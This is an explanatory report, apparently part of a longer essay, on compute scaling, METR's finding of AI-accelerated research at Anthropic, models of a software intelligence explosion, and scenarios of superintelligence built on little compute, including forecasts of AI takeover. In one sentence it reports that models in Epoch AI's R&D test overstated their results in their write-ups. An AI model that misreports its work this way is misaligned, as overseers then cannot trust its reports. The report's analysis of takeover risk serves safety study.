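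With a fixed scaling law and steady growth in compute, loss should fall by a little less each year, so something else must have changed. One possibility is that AI systems had begun to help OpenAI's researchers find better methods. The best evidence for this comes from Anthropic, which let METR examine its internal data. According to *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026), METR found that Anthropic's rate of progress had roughly doubled, which it attributes mostly to AI, while growth in training compute did not speed up. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) quotes METR as being "confident" about the last point.

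If AI can speed up research this much without faster growth in compute, a software intelligence explosion becomes more plausible. But METR measured Anthropic's overall capabilities rather than OpenAI's pretraining, and Anthropic redacted much of the evidence. There were also other causes, and dprkay notes that two of the 11 researchers METR quoted named hiring as a leading one.

*gw's Shortform* (2026), by the anonymous poster gw, offers a more mundane explanation for the sharp fall in 2026, in which delayed scaling combined with saved-up human research and AI assistance need not have contributed much. According to the post, OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, while its researchers kept finding improvements that no large run had yet used, and then it fixed the problem. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described a model code-named Spud, from around March 2026, as two years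 of research coming to fruition at once. GPT-6.2 followed five or six months after Spud. Outside estimates put the largest training runs at three or four months, so OpenAI would have had time to scale up again.

The flat stretch before 2026 fits this explanation well. Mowshowitz points out that loss differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. A rough calculation suggests that those slow years were more unusual than the faster progress that followed. If half of a loss of 0.9 is reducible, which is a guess, and the Chinchilla exponents apply to OpenAI's code, then compute growing 4.3-fold a year would lower the loss by about 0.09 in the first year, four times the rate METR found before 2026. If algorithms also became three times as efficient each year, the fall would be about 0.14, close to the rate METR found afterwards. Under these assumptions, OpenAI could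 have reached its 2026 rate by resuming normal progress, without an unprecedented burst of discovery.

The data could also be misleading. According to Mowshowitz, the philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the graph is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits the held-out sample is small. Another possible problem is that OpenAI changed the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, with GPT-4o. If a model's total loss on a passage is 900, its average loss per token is 0.90 if the tokenizer cuts the passage into 1,000 tokens and 1.00 if it cuts it into 900, although the predictions are equally good. A new tokenizer that made fewer, longer tokens could have hidden some of GPT-4o's improvement over GPT-4, unless OpenAI corrected for it.

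That would help explain the flat years, but a change in 2024 can't explain a sudden fall in 2026. Also, if AI models wrote much of the code in the sample, later models from the same family might predict it well for reasons that have little to do with general ability.

The loss curve that Anthropic published on 4 December provides a partial check. The two companies' values are not directly comparable, because Anthropic divides text into many more tokens per word, which lowers its loss per token (Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*), but the slopes are still informative. Techkoll reports METR's view that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly than OpenAI's, partly because Anthropic's had kept falling in the years when OpenAI's was fairly flat.

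This makes a pure artefact less likely, since the companies used different test data. It also favours gw's explanation for most of the contrast, because the company that had not stalled recovered less dramatically. AI assistance may still explain part of the speed-up at both companies. Someone with OpenAI's compute figures could settle much of this by comparing each model's loss with what its compute alone would predict.

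### Why test scores didn't accelerate at the same time

OpenAI's models improved quickly at prediction in 2026, but the best test scores across all companies rose at almost the same rate as before. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many tests into one score, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. In Epoch AI's data, the best score from any company rose from 155.1 in December 2025 to 162.5 in June 2026. That is about 15 points a year, compared with the 14 points a year that Epoch AI calculates for reasoning models since September 2024.

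The index had accelerated earlier, when the loss was nearly flat. Before companies introduced reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before answering, the best score rose by only about 6 points a year. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested for this acceleration on four measures of capability by fitting eight kinds of curve to the earlier data and checking how well each predicted the results of later models. Progress had sped up on three of the measures. The best description was a one-off jump when reasoning models arrived, followed by progress two to three times as fast.

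In a note on 5 December 2026, three METR researchers suggested why the loss and the capability indices give different results. According to Techkoll, they think models differ in how effectively they use additional output tokens as well as in how well they predict text. A model that makes better use of a long chain of thought can score higher on tests even if its base model (the model after pretraining) has hardly changed. Neither the ECI nor METR's index holds the number of output tokens fixed, so both would reflect this kind of progress, while the loss would not.

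On this account, OpenAI's models would have improved from 2024 to 2025 mainly by making better use of output tokens, and pretraining would have contributed more in 2026. The index could rise at a steady rate throughout. METR presents this as a hypothesis and says its notes get less review than its reports. The hypothesis can be tested, because if it is right, scores on questions that models must answer immediately, without a chain of thought, should follow the loss more closely than the ECI does.

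### Higher scores at the same loss

The strongest evidence that pretraining explains only part of AI progress comes from models with nearly identical pretraining losses. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer and lead author of the 2020 scaling law paper, compares such models in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's response to OpenAI's release. He points out that pretraining loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary, gives the losses and capability scores from his comparison. Epoch AI's public scores, in the last column, are close to his capability scores.

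| Model | Pretraining loss | Score in Kaplan's comparison | Epoch AI's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 | 128.8 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 | 142.7 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 | 147.1 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 | 137.6 |

GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, but o1 scores 15.5 points higher. o3 scores 22 points higher than GPT-4o, a gain that would have taken more than three years at the rate of progress before reasoning models. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 was better at predicting text than o3 but scored 12 points lower. Epoch AI's uncertainty ranges for those two models don't overlap, so noise in the tests probably doesn't explain the difference.

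Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had about the same loss, but their scores rose from 130 to 133 to 140. Another example is R1, a reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek built on the base model of DeepSeek-V3. Epoch AI gives V3 a score of 133.1 and R1, which came out less than a month later, 139.7.

These results are compatible with Pachocki's view that other techniques mostly harness the intelligence from pretraining, but only if "harness" is read broadly. Reinforcement learning may have taught o3 to use knowledge that was already in its base model. Even so, what the finished system can do depends heavily on whether someone has done this training, which can't be inferred from the loss.

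The improvement may also be narrower than it looks from the scores. Epoch AI notes that the three measures that accelerated mostly test mathematics and programming, where computers can check answers and reinforcement learning is easiest to use. The fourth, based on WeirdML, a set of machine-learning tasks, had not accelerated. It gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that recent training hasn't focused on. But Epoch AI had only about a year of earlier data for WeirdML, so it could have missed a change.

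Reinforcement learning could account for some of the speed-up that METR attributes to AI assistance. The blogger nostalgebraist observes in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024) that each company's scores began rising about twice as fast just once, OpenAI's in 2024 and Anthropic's in late 2025. AI coding assistants weren't good enough in 2024 to explain OpenAI's acceleration, so Anthropic may have reached the same stage of large-scale reinforcement learning a year later. That seems a serious alternative to METR's explanation, although similar-looking accelerations can have different causes.

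### What reinforcement learning and inference cost

o3's improvement still required compute, since reinforcement learning and inference both use it. Epoch AI points out that heavier reinforcement learning, more inference compute and long chains of thought arrived within a few months of each other, which makes it hard to say how much each contributed.

In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), Ord tried to compare the benefits of more compute for reinforcement learning and for inference, using graphs that OpenAI had published of o1's performance on a mathematics competition. He estimated that matching the benefit of 100 times more inference compute would take about 10,000 times more reinforcement learning compute, so a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute raised the score by about half as much as a tenfold increase in inference compute. The estimate comes from one model on one kind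 of test, so the exact ratio may not apply elsewhere.

Reinforcement learning takes a lot of compute because a pass-or-fail grade contains at most one bit of information about an attempt that may be thousands of tokens long. In pretraining, the model gets a correction at every token.

Companies could ignore this inefficiency while they were using very little compute for reinforcement learning. Suppose pretraining uses 100 units of compute and reinforcement learning uses 1. Increasing reinforcement learning a hundredfold raises the total from 101 to 200, so the company gets a large improvement for about twice the compute. The next hundredfold increase raises the total about 50 times, from 200 to 10,100. By dprkay's guess, reinforcement learning already takes such a high share of training compute that companies may not be able to double the share again. If so, they can no longer get large improvements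 for relatively little extra compute, and further gains will depend on increasing total compute or on more efficient methods of reinforcement learning.

Inference compute has a different limit, because the developer pays for it with every use. Letting a model think 100 times longer is affordable for a few important problems but not for a billion users' everyday questions. This matters for catastrophic risk because an attacker or a government might care about only a few problems, and the most dangerous thing a model can do may require far more inference compute than ordinary use does.

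### Which gains still needed large compute?

Patel and Han's result gives a rough idea of how much developers can gain from better pretraining methods without large training runs. A developer with 10^19 FLOP and the best public methods of 2025 could do about as well as one with 4.4 × 10^20 FLOP could have done in 2019. That is a big gain, but the *Thomson* model described earlier, which is far from the largest, used about a thousand times more compute than that. Better public methods did not come close to making up for a lack of chips. The comparison leaves out reinforcement learning and distillation.

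The gains from GPT-4o to o3 needed a large base model, but OpenAI already had one that was large enough. For a company with such a model, early reinforcement learning added a lot of capability for relatively little extra compute. A company with only a very weak model could not have got the same result, because reinforcement learning can only strengthen successful attempts if the model sometimes succeeds.

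Much of the improvement in OpenAI's loss during 2026 probably needed larger training runs, if gw is right about the delay. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM also needed larger runs. Anthropic's acceleration is harder to classify. Faster growth in training compute didn't cause it, but compute was still growing, and new methods may have worked partly because each generation of models was larger than the last.

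Davidson accepts that Anthropic's experience counts against the most extreme claim about compute bottlenecks, that more research effort barely helps unless compute growth speeds up too. He thinks it leaves open whether progress would slow sharply if training runs stopped growing and researchers could no longer benefit from algorithms that work only at a new scale. METR saw no sign that compute would become a serious bottleneck over the following 12 months, but it wasn't confident. Its forecast was also for a company that is still buying chips, so it is weak evidence about one that has stopped.

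## Could AI that improves AI outrun the growth of compute?

In a software intelligence explosion, AI progress would keep accelerating even after companies stopped adding chips. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good wrote that an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, and that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. Nine economists disagree with him in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026). They point out that even a fully automated researcher could run out of easy discoveries or something else that research needs.

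An intelligence explosion would be dangerous mainly because of its speed. It would leave less time for safeguards, and it could suddenly give a company with a small technical lead far more power than its rivals. Anthropic accepts in *When AI builds itself* that AI able to build its own successors might increase the risk of people losing control of AI.

### How the loop works

Suppose a company has an AI system that can do research on training methods. The system proposes a change to the training procedure, writes the code, trains a few small models to see whether the change helps, and keeps it if it does. The company then trains its next model with the changes that worked. This model took no more compute to train than the last one but is more capable, so it is better at research. It may also need less compute to run at a given level of ability, in which case the same chips can run more copies.

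Davidson divides the loop into three stages. More capable AI supplies more research labour, more labour increases the total research effort, and more effort raises capability again. The acceleration can fail at any stage. The system might write excellent code but choose poor experiments, or a huge number of artificial researchers might spend most of their time waiting for chips. Even if neither happens, the remaining discoveries may be so hard that much more effort yields few of them.

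Forecasters describe how quickly discoveries get harder with a single number:

r = (growth rate of algorithmic efficiency) / (growth rate of research inputs)

The inputs are human or AI researchers and the compute they use. Efficiency and inputs both grow by multiplication, so r is the ratio of the logarithms of their growth factors. If efficiency triples in a year while inputs double, r is ln 3 / ln 2, or about 1.6. If inputs also triple, r is 1.

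Cunningham and colleagues' loose estimate of r is about 1, because algorithmic efficiency, staff and chips have each roughly tripled every year. They also cite 10-fold annual growth in efficiency when later stages of training are included, which would make r about 2.1. However, OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. If research inputs are now growing much faster than threefold a year, a current estimate of r could be well below 1.

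### Two runs with the chips held fixed

A simple calculation shows why it matters so much whether r is above or below 1. Assume that AI does all the research, that doubling software efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers the chips can run, and that doubling the number of researchers doubles the pace of research. Also assume that the first doubling of efficiency takes six months.

After each doubling, the next one is harder. By the definition of r, research effort has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r) for the next doubling to take the same time as the last. But effort has only doubled, so

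time for next doubling = time for last doubling × 2^(1/r) / 2

Each doubling takes 0.79 times as long as the one before if r is 1.5, and 1.26 times as long if r is 0.75.

| Efficiency reached | Months for this doubling if r = 1.5 | Months for this doubling if r = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| 2× | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| 4× | 4.8 | 7.6 |
| 8× | 3.8 | 9.5 |
| 16× | 3.0 | 12.0 |
| 32× | 2.4 | 15.1 |
| 64× | 1.9 | 19.0 |
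| 128× | 1.5 | 24.0 |

After 23 months, efficiency has risen 128-fold in the first run and eightfold in the second. A thousandfold gain takes a little over two years in the first and more than 17 years in the second. The formula for the first run gives infinite efficiency by month 29, which is impossible, so something it leaves out would limit the gains before then.

Forecasters call the second run a fizzle, though an eightfold gain in two years without any new chips is still a lot of progress. Davidson expects that automating AI research would make progress two to three times faster, even if the pace never increased after that, and he doubts that society could cope with this. Automated research could therefore be dangerous even without a software intelligence explosion.

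### Experiments need compute

The calculation assumes that research needs only researchers. In practice someone has to test the ideas, and tests of training methods use a lot of chips. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which software progress is proportional to

(labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

If a company has ten times as much labour and no more compute, its research goes about 3.5 times as fast. In the run with r at 1.5, this constraint is enough to prevent the explosion. Each doubling of efficiency still doubles the labour, but total effort now rises by a factor of only 1.46, and it would have to rise by a factor of 1.59 to keep up the pace. Each doubling therefore takes about 8% longer than the last. With these exponents and a fixed supply of experiments, progress would accelerate only if r exceeded about 1.8.

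However, better software might also reduce the number of chips that experiments need. If a test that took 1,000 chips last year takes 500 this year, a fixed stock of chips can run twice as many tests, and the original calculation is about right. This improvement would not help if useful experiments have to grow along with the leading models. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure how easily labour can replace compute, using data on four leading AI companies from 2014 to 2024. The two versions of their model gave conflicting results, so the historical data do not settle the question.

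Some recent evidence suggests that experiments are a constraint. *Grendel1209's Shortform* (2026) describes figures that OpenAI published in November. Researchers' use of coding tools had risen about 900% since July, and lines of code per contributor had followed the same trend, but the number of experiments per researcher had almost levelled off. Grendel1209 considers this a reason to doubt that AI has greatly accelerated research. The slowdown in experiments is consistent with a shortage of chips, although researchers who plan more carefully with AI's help might also learn more from each experiment.

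### Algorithms that need scale

The second objection is that larger training runs have inflated past estimates of r. Some algorithms, such as the transformer, help mainly at large scale, so the efficiency gains researchers measured while compute was growing might have been smaller if the number of chips had stayed fixed.

In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) illustrates the problem with invented numbers. A company trains its best model of 2025 with 10^25 FLOP and its best model of 2026 with 3 × 10^25 FLOP and newer algorithms. The old algorithms would have needed 10^26 FLOP to match the new model, so the gain appears to be 10^26 / (3 × 10^25), or about 3. To remove the effect of the larger run, the company can train a model with the new algorithms on 10^25 FLOP. The old algorithms would need 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP to match this smaller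 model, so the gain with compute held constant is 2.5.

The correction could change the conclusion, although Davidson thinks it is probably too small to matter much. Because r depends on the logarithm of the gain, lowering the gain from 3.3 (the unrounded figure) to 2.5 would lower r by about a quarter. An estimate of 1.2 would become 0.9, which would change the prediction from accelerating progress to slowing progress. Davidson's better argument is that companies probably measure their progress every few months. Training compute grows much less in three months than in a year, so there is less to correct for.

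More frequent measurement doesn't help if researchers can't discover or test some algorithms without larger runs. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme case, in which capability is

C = min(A, T) × T

where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. Better algorithms help only until A reaches T, after which capability stays at T² until the company gets more compute. They also suggest a way out. Researchers may have found so many algorithms for large runs because their employers kept paying for large runs. A company that could get no more chips would have a reason to look for methods that suit small ones, and AI systems could join the search. How much there is to find is hard to judge from a period in which the leading companies had little reason to look.

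### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most important evidence that the loop has started is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent 11 weeks at the company. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied Anthropic's internal data on test scores, training compute and staffing. They took no payment, though Anthropic gave them free use of its models.

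The team concluded that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Scores on the main measure, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, were rising 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that other ways of analysing the benchmarks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that the figure fell to 1.4 when the team included other companies' models. The team tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, but thought other causes had played a larger part in late 2025.

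If AI has doubled the overall rate of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more than that. In the earlier figures from Alexander, better algorithms account for 46% of the growth in effective compute. For the total to double while compute grows at its old rate, that 46% has to become 146% of the old total, so algorithms have to improve about 3.2 times as fast. If labour and experiments matter equally, labour has to increase by the square of that, or about tenfold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, gets a similar figure with a slightly different calculation and notes that Anthropic's staff informally report a 12-fold gain.

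Those self-reports may be far too high. Anthropic's staff said that Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026, made them four times as productive, but Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research estimated the true figure at about 1.6. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd calculates that a 1.6-fold gain in labour would make overall progress only about 1.2 times as fast. Either AI became much more useful to researchers within about half a year, or something else explains much of the doubling.

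nostalgebraist's suggestion that Anthropic merely scaled up reinforcement learning later than OpenAI is a serious candidate. If AI assistance had added a second acceleration to the one from reasoning models, nostalgebraist argues, the best score in the industry should now be rising about four times as fast as before 2024. It isn't. The lower estimate of 1.4 for all companies together fits this explanation quite well. The two explanations also make different predictions. Late reinforcement learning should produce one lasting increase in speed, as it did at OpenAI, while a feedback loop that is getting stronger should make progress speed up repeatedly.

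Tadepalli accepts that AI contributed to the acceleration but thinks METR overstates how much. A company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to give them more chips for experiments. If Anthropic did so in proportion to AI's help, AI would account for less than half of the acceleration. METR is confident that training compute didn't grow faster, but that may not rule this out, because companies use most of their research compute for things other than final training runs. However, Tadepalli infers the extra chips from Anthropic's incentives and has no data showing that it bought them.

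Outsiders can't resolve these disagreements because Anthropic redacted what METR calls "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it did this to avoid helping other AI developers. METR was still free to publish its main conclusions, and it acknowledges that much of the redacted evidence had more than one plausible interpretation. Cotra points out that the redactions include the reasons for attributing most of the acceleration to AI. The acceleration is also hard to check. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could see a single jump at Mythos and otherwise no change in the rate of progress. The case for a continuing acceleration depends on models that Anthropic hasn't released.

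The finding that Anthropic is improving faster therefore seems fairly secure, and the finding that AI is the main cause seems much less so.

### Is the loop strong enough to sustain itself?

Research can speed up without the loop being self-sustaining. Cunningham and colleagues give a rough test for today, when AI does only part of the research. They estimate that raising a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index by one point takes about 15% more algorithmic efficiency, which takes about 15% more research effort if r is 1. In that case, the loop can sustain itself if each extra point makes AI useful enough to add at least 15% to research effort.

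One comparison uses two Claude models whose scores differ by 16 points, 3.7 Sonnet from February 2025 and Opus 4.8. It assumes that AI gave engineers no clear benefit at the time of 3.7 Sonnet and, generously, that the fourfold gain reported by Anthropic's staff was accurate at the time of Opus 4.8. Each point then multiplies the gain by 4^(1/16), an increase of about 9%, well below the threshold.

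The figure seems to be rising. If the self-reported gain went from fourfold in April 2026 to 12-fold in early November, and scores rose at Epoch AI's recent rate of 15 points a year, or about nine points in those seven months, the gain per point was about 13%. This calculation has all the problems of the self-reports. It also treats extra labour as extra research effort, although experiments are part of that effort too, so the true figure is probably lower. In a July note about the paper, two METR researchers who co-wrote it called their estimates very loose and said they couldn't rule out a long and rapid acceleration (METR, 2026).

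Direct tests of AI models as researchers have produced less impressive results than the surveys. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* described a test in which two models tried to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they hadn't seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. The models' write-ups also overstated their results, which is worrying if nobody has time to check their work. Two newer models did better but still didn't fully solve the task, and they already knew about the human method.

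Cunningham and colleagues describe a similar pattern in an earlier METR experiment, which asked AI agents to speed up the training of a small language model that human volunteers had already optimised heavily. The agents found some improvements cheaply but stopped finding more after spending a few thousand dollars. Human contributors could keep speeding up the training for about $2,500 per additional 1%.

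These results are compatible with a large acceleration at Anthropic, because both experiments tested AI working alone, whereas Anthropic's researchers can choose the problem, reject bad ideas and leave the rest to the model. In a comparison by Anthropic that the economists cite, Mythos Preview made better research decisions than humans 64% of the time, up from 50% for Claude models released in 2025. But a software intelligence explosion needs AI to do nearly all the work, because otherwise a fixed number of human researchers would eventually limit progress. The two experiments suggest that AI models were not close to doing that in mid-2026, at least for inventing new methods.

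The acceleration could also be temporary. Suppose training involves two processes, each taking half the compute, and AI is good at improving only one of them. Even if AI cut that process's compute to zero, training would become only twice as efficient. Some improvements also have a natural limit. A program that already uses 50% of a chip's theoretical capacity can become at most twice as fast. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, such as making models cheaper to run, and less with new network designs, which are expensive to test. Progress might then come in spurts as AI exhausts one kind of improvement and gradually learns to find another.

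They also doubt that the loop would improve every ability equally. It needs AI that is good at improving algorithms to keep going, but not AI that can run a laboratory or persuade voters. AI could improve quickly at mathematics and software but slowly at less tidy subjects. This would limit some routes to catastrophe but not all, since breaking into computer systems is closer to software than to politics. A narrow system might also discover a much more efficient way to learn, and the other abilities could then follow quickly.

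### Three forecasts

Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, sees about a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if AI companies don't slow down (Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*). He means systems so capable that humans would have very little chance of controlling them, and Patel describes them as powerful enough to overthrow the government. Christiano put the risk of an AI takeover in that year closer to 10% than to 1%.

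In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, thinks it more than 50% likely that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Ege Erdil, now at Google DeepMind, puts the chance at around 20%. Erdil says their main disagreement is over the software loop. He thinks the evidence is too weak to expect it to continue for many orders of magnitude and deliver something like ten years of progress in six months. Kokotajlo thinks it slightly more likely than not that companies will fully automate AI research in 2027. He expects AI systems' remaining weaknesses to disappear fairly quickly after that.

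Christiano's forecast covers a shorter period than the other two, concerns a more extreme capability and assumes that nobody slows down. If his one in three applied to each of two successive years, the chance over both years would be about 56%, close to Kokotajlo's view. Even Erdil's figure is high for an event of this kind, and his median date for full automation is much later, 2040. All three forecasts are personal judgements. Nobody has estimated r, with chips held fixed, well enough to derive any of them.

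### An alternative to scaling, or its continuation?

At present, AI that improves AI is a continuation of scaling. The systems that help with research came from very large training runs, and companies test their ideas on a growing stock of chips. Cunningham and colleagues treat as a separate feedback loop the process in which better models bring in revenue that pays for more chips. This loop could accelerate progress even if the software loop alone would fizzle out.

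AI that improves AI would become an alternative to scaling compute if progress kept accelerating after compute stopped growing. Someone who tracked only the size of training runs would then see little change while capability rose enormously. To find out how close this is, companies could publish the comparison Davidson describes, in which they train models with their newest algorithms on last year's amount of compute. They could also report how much compute they use for experiments.

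Even then, chips would matter. On the simple model, a company with 1% of a rival's chips can run only 1% as many AI researchers, and far fewer experiments, so an explosion would probably begin at one of the companies with the largest data centres. Based on his analysis, Tadepalli favours restricting research compute. A limit on the size of individual training runs would still let a company use the same chips for thousands of smaller experiments.

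## Could a new kind of AI become dangerous on little compute?

A small company might overtake the largest AI developers by finding a far more efficient way for AI to learn, though it couldn't match them by using the same methods on fewer chips. In *Foom & Doom 1* ("foom" is slang for a sudden leap in AI ability), Steven Byrnes (2025) predicts that a small group will discover a new learning algorithm. Byrnes, a physicist who does AI safety research at the Astera Institute, thinks AI based on it could go from unimpressive to superintelligent in two years or less, on hardware that tens of thousands of people could get. If that happened, tracking only the largest training runs would give no warning.

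### Yudkowsky's small team

Ten or twenty years ago, people who worried about AI often discussed a scenario in which a small team builds a system that needs very little compute, and within days, weeks or perhaps months the system improves itself until it is superintelligent. Yudkowsky did the most to promote this scenario.

According to Byrnes, most AI safety researchers now think this scenario is extremely unlikely or already refuted. The most capable AI systems have come from a large industry. Yudkowsky expected a small group to build them, and Christiano has cited this as a reason to doubt Yudkowsky's judgement.

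Byrnes defends most of the scenario but thinks it doesn't need self-improvement, because an AI that could greatly improve AI research would already be good at figuring out unfamiliar things in general. By that point, the dangerous step would have happened. Self-improvement might shorten the last part of the process, but most of the AI's capability would come from the new algorithm.

### From the brain to a gaming GPU

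Byrnes takes the human brain as proof that a powerful and fairly simple learning algorithm exists. The human genome has about three billion letters, which would fit in less than a gigabyte, and only some of them concern the brain. That is far too little to list what an adult knows, so the genes must mostly specify a way of learning. The cortex, the brain's outer layer, also looks like one design repeated about 100 million times. Humans went from the savannah to farming, computers and rockets with this same design. Nobody knows how the cortex works, so Byrnes infers that at least one very important learning algorithm is still undiscovered.

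His next premise is that language models lack this algorithm. Byrnes describes pretraining as imitation, because the model's prediction of what a person would write becomes its own output. Imitation produces impressive abilities quickly, but he thinks it can't go beyond existing human knowledge. Children who grow up without a grammatical language will invent one together, as deaf children did in Nicaragua, but he argues that a language model trained on text without any grammar would not. He believes language models will never reach superintelligence, but he doesn't argue for this in the essay.

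Byrnes also thinks the new kind of AI would need very little further research once it became useful. A language model can draw on human knowledge from the start, whereas a system that learned more like a brain would have to work most things out for itself. He compares it to AlphaZero, a program that learned board games by playing against itself. Getting such a program to the level of a skilled human is hard, but getting it from there to far above the best humans takes little more work. He guesses that going from the first clearly impressive system to superintelligence would take between zero and 30 person-years of research. *AI 2027* forecasts that the same step would take millions of person-years.

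The final premise is that this kind of AI would need little compute. Byrnes guesses that AI with human ability and speed could be trained from scratch and run on roughly one consumer gaming GPU, the graphics chip in a home computer. He estimates that training would take a thousandth of the compute that leading language models used in 2022. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, and a thousandth of that is 2 × 10^22 FLOP, about 47,000 times less than the estimate for GPT-6 Astra.

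These figures are only roughly consistent. A gaming GPU that performed 2 × 10^14 operations a second would need about three years for 2 × 10^22 FLOP, but Byrnes says "many months". In practice he expects researchers to use something like ten H100s, a common data-centre chip. At about 10^15 operations a second each, they could do 1.2 × 10^22 FLOP in two weeks, which fits his expectation that training would take a couple of weeks. Ten H100s are still cheap by the industry's standards, and governments would find them almost impossible to track.

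Together these premises imply very little warning. Byrnes thinks this kind of AI would go from "seemingly irrelevant" to superintelligent in two years at most, possibly within a single training run. The developers wouldn't need to sell a product to pay for more chips, so they might never release an early version. In 2025 he thought the new paradigm, a fundamentally different approach to AI, was probably 5 to 25 years away.

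### What a brain's lifetime of learning would cost

The brain is also the best evidence that such a system might be cheap to train. In the discussion below the essay, one reader estimated that a human lifetime's learning takes perhaps 3 × 10^23 FLOP. A brain doing the equivalent of 10^15 operations a second would reach that total in about ten years (3 × 10^8 seconds). The reader estimated that this much compute cost roughly $200,000 in 2025 and would cost about $30,000 in 2030. Byrnes's own estimate is 15 times lower, and that amount of compute would have cost about $13,000 at the 2025 price.

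If the brain's algorithm needs only that much compute, thousands of research groups already have enough to test candidate algorithms at full scale, which was not true when neuroscientists began looking for it. The reader thought this meant human-level AI had about a 20% chance of arriving within ten years, even if progress on language models stalled.

But a newborn's brain has more built in than an untrained network does. Evolution selected its learning algorithm over hundreds of millions of years, and developers who don't know the algorithm may have to repeat some of that search. In Cotra's 2020 forecast, the compute estimate based on evolution was more than 10^17 times the lifetime estimate. Human engineers should be able to search far more efficiently than evolution did, though nobody knows how much more. The lifetime estimate is therefore a guess at how much compute a training run would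 take for someone who already has the right algorithm, and it leaves out the search for that algorithm.

FLOP may also be the wrong unit. Another reader objected that the brain's strength is its enormous number of connections, and that a GPU is much slower at fetching stored numbers than at doing arithmetic with them. The reader put the requirement for matching one brain at about 5,000 GPUs, an unchecked figure from a chatbot. The general point is still a serious problem for the claim about a single gaming GPU.

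### Would somebody have found it already?

Companies have enormous incentives to find a better algorithm and haven't found one, so perhaps none exists. Byrnes concedes that valuable technologies rarely go undiscovered for years after they become possible, though he gives a few examples, such as wheels on suitcases. He also suggests that an idea could be simple and still hard to find. The Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, has gone unsolved for well over a century despite a million-dollar prize, but a proof might still turn out to be simple, because many proofs look elegant once somebody has found them.

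A related objection is that several alternatives to the transformer, such as Mamba and RWKV, roughly match it without doing much better. One reader took this to suggest that all of them share a bottleneck and that most gains come from scale. Another replied that the shared bottleneck could be the overall approach. These networks process text differently, but developers train all of them to predict it, so their similar results don't reveal much about an algorithm that learns in some other way.

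Byrnes notes that loss falls at different rates for transformers and for the older LSTMs, and he concludes that today's relationship between compute and performance needn't hold for the next paradigm. But the transformer is a poor precedent for a new kind of AI that is dangerous on little compute, because Gundlach and colleagues found that its advantage over the LSTM was small in small training runs and grew with compute. If the next major algorithm behaves the same way, the companies with the largest data centres will benefit most, and somebody with one GPU may not notice that it is better.

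Readers also doubted that the brain's algorithm is simple. The genome's small size limits how complicated the algorithm can be, but leaves plenty of room for, say, 20 separate tricks, each of which might take years to discover. Even a short description can be hard to find. One reader thought that 30 pages would be enough to explain how modern language models work, yet they took many years of research to develop.

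### Weak versions first?

The strongest objection to the basement scenario is that weaker versions of the new AI would come first and people would notice them. Another comment credits a version of this objection to Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. Before anybody can train a superintelligence on a gaming GPU, somebody will probably have a version of the same algorithm that needs a thousand times more compute. A company with a large cluster could use that version, and might combine it with language models to get results sooner. On this view, large companies would have AI that could do much of AI research more than a year before a gaming GPU was enough to train a superintelligence.

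Byrnes replies that the clumsy versions would attract little attention because language models would still be better at almost everything. An early system would look impressive only once it could do something language models can't, and by then it would be nearly finished. He also doubts that adding imitation would help. A person who hears something baffling asks what it means, and a reflex to repeat it would probably get in the way of understanding.

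One reader answered that evolution improves things in small steps, so each component of the brain's algorithm must have been useful when it first appeared. Another pointed out that engineers might not rediscover the components in that order. Someone who copied a modern steam engine piece by piece could find that nothing worked until the last piece was in place, even though its inventors had reached it through a series of working engines.

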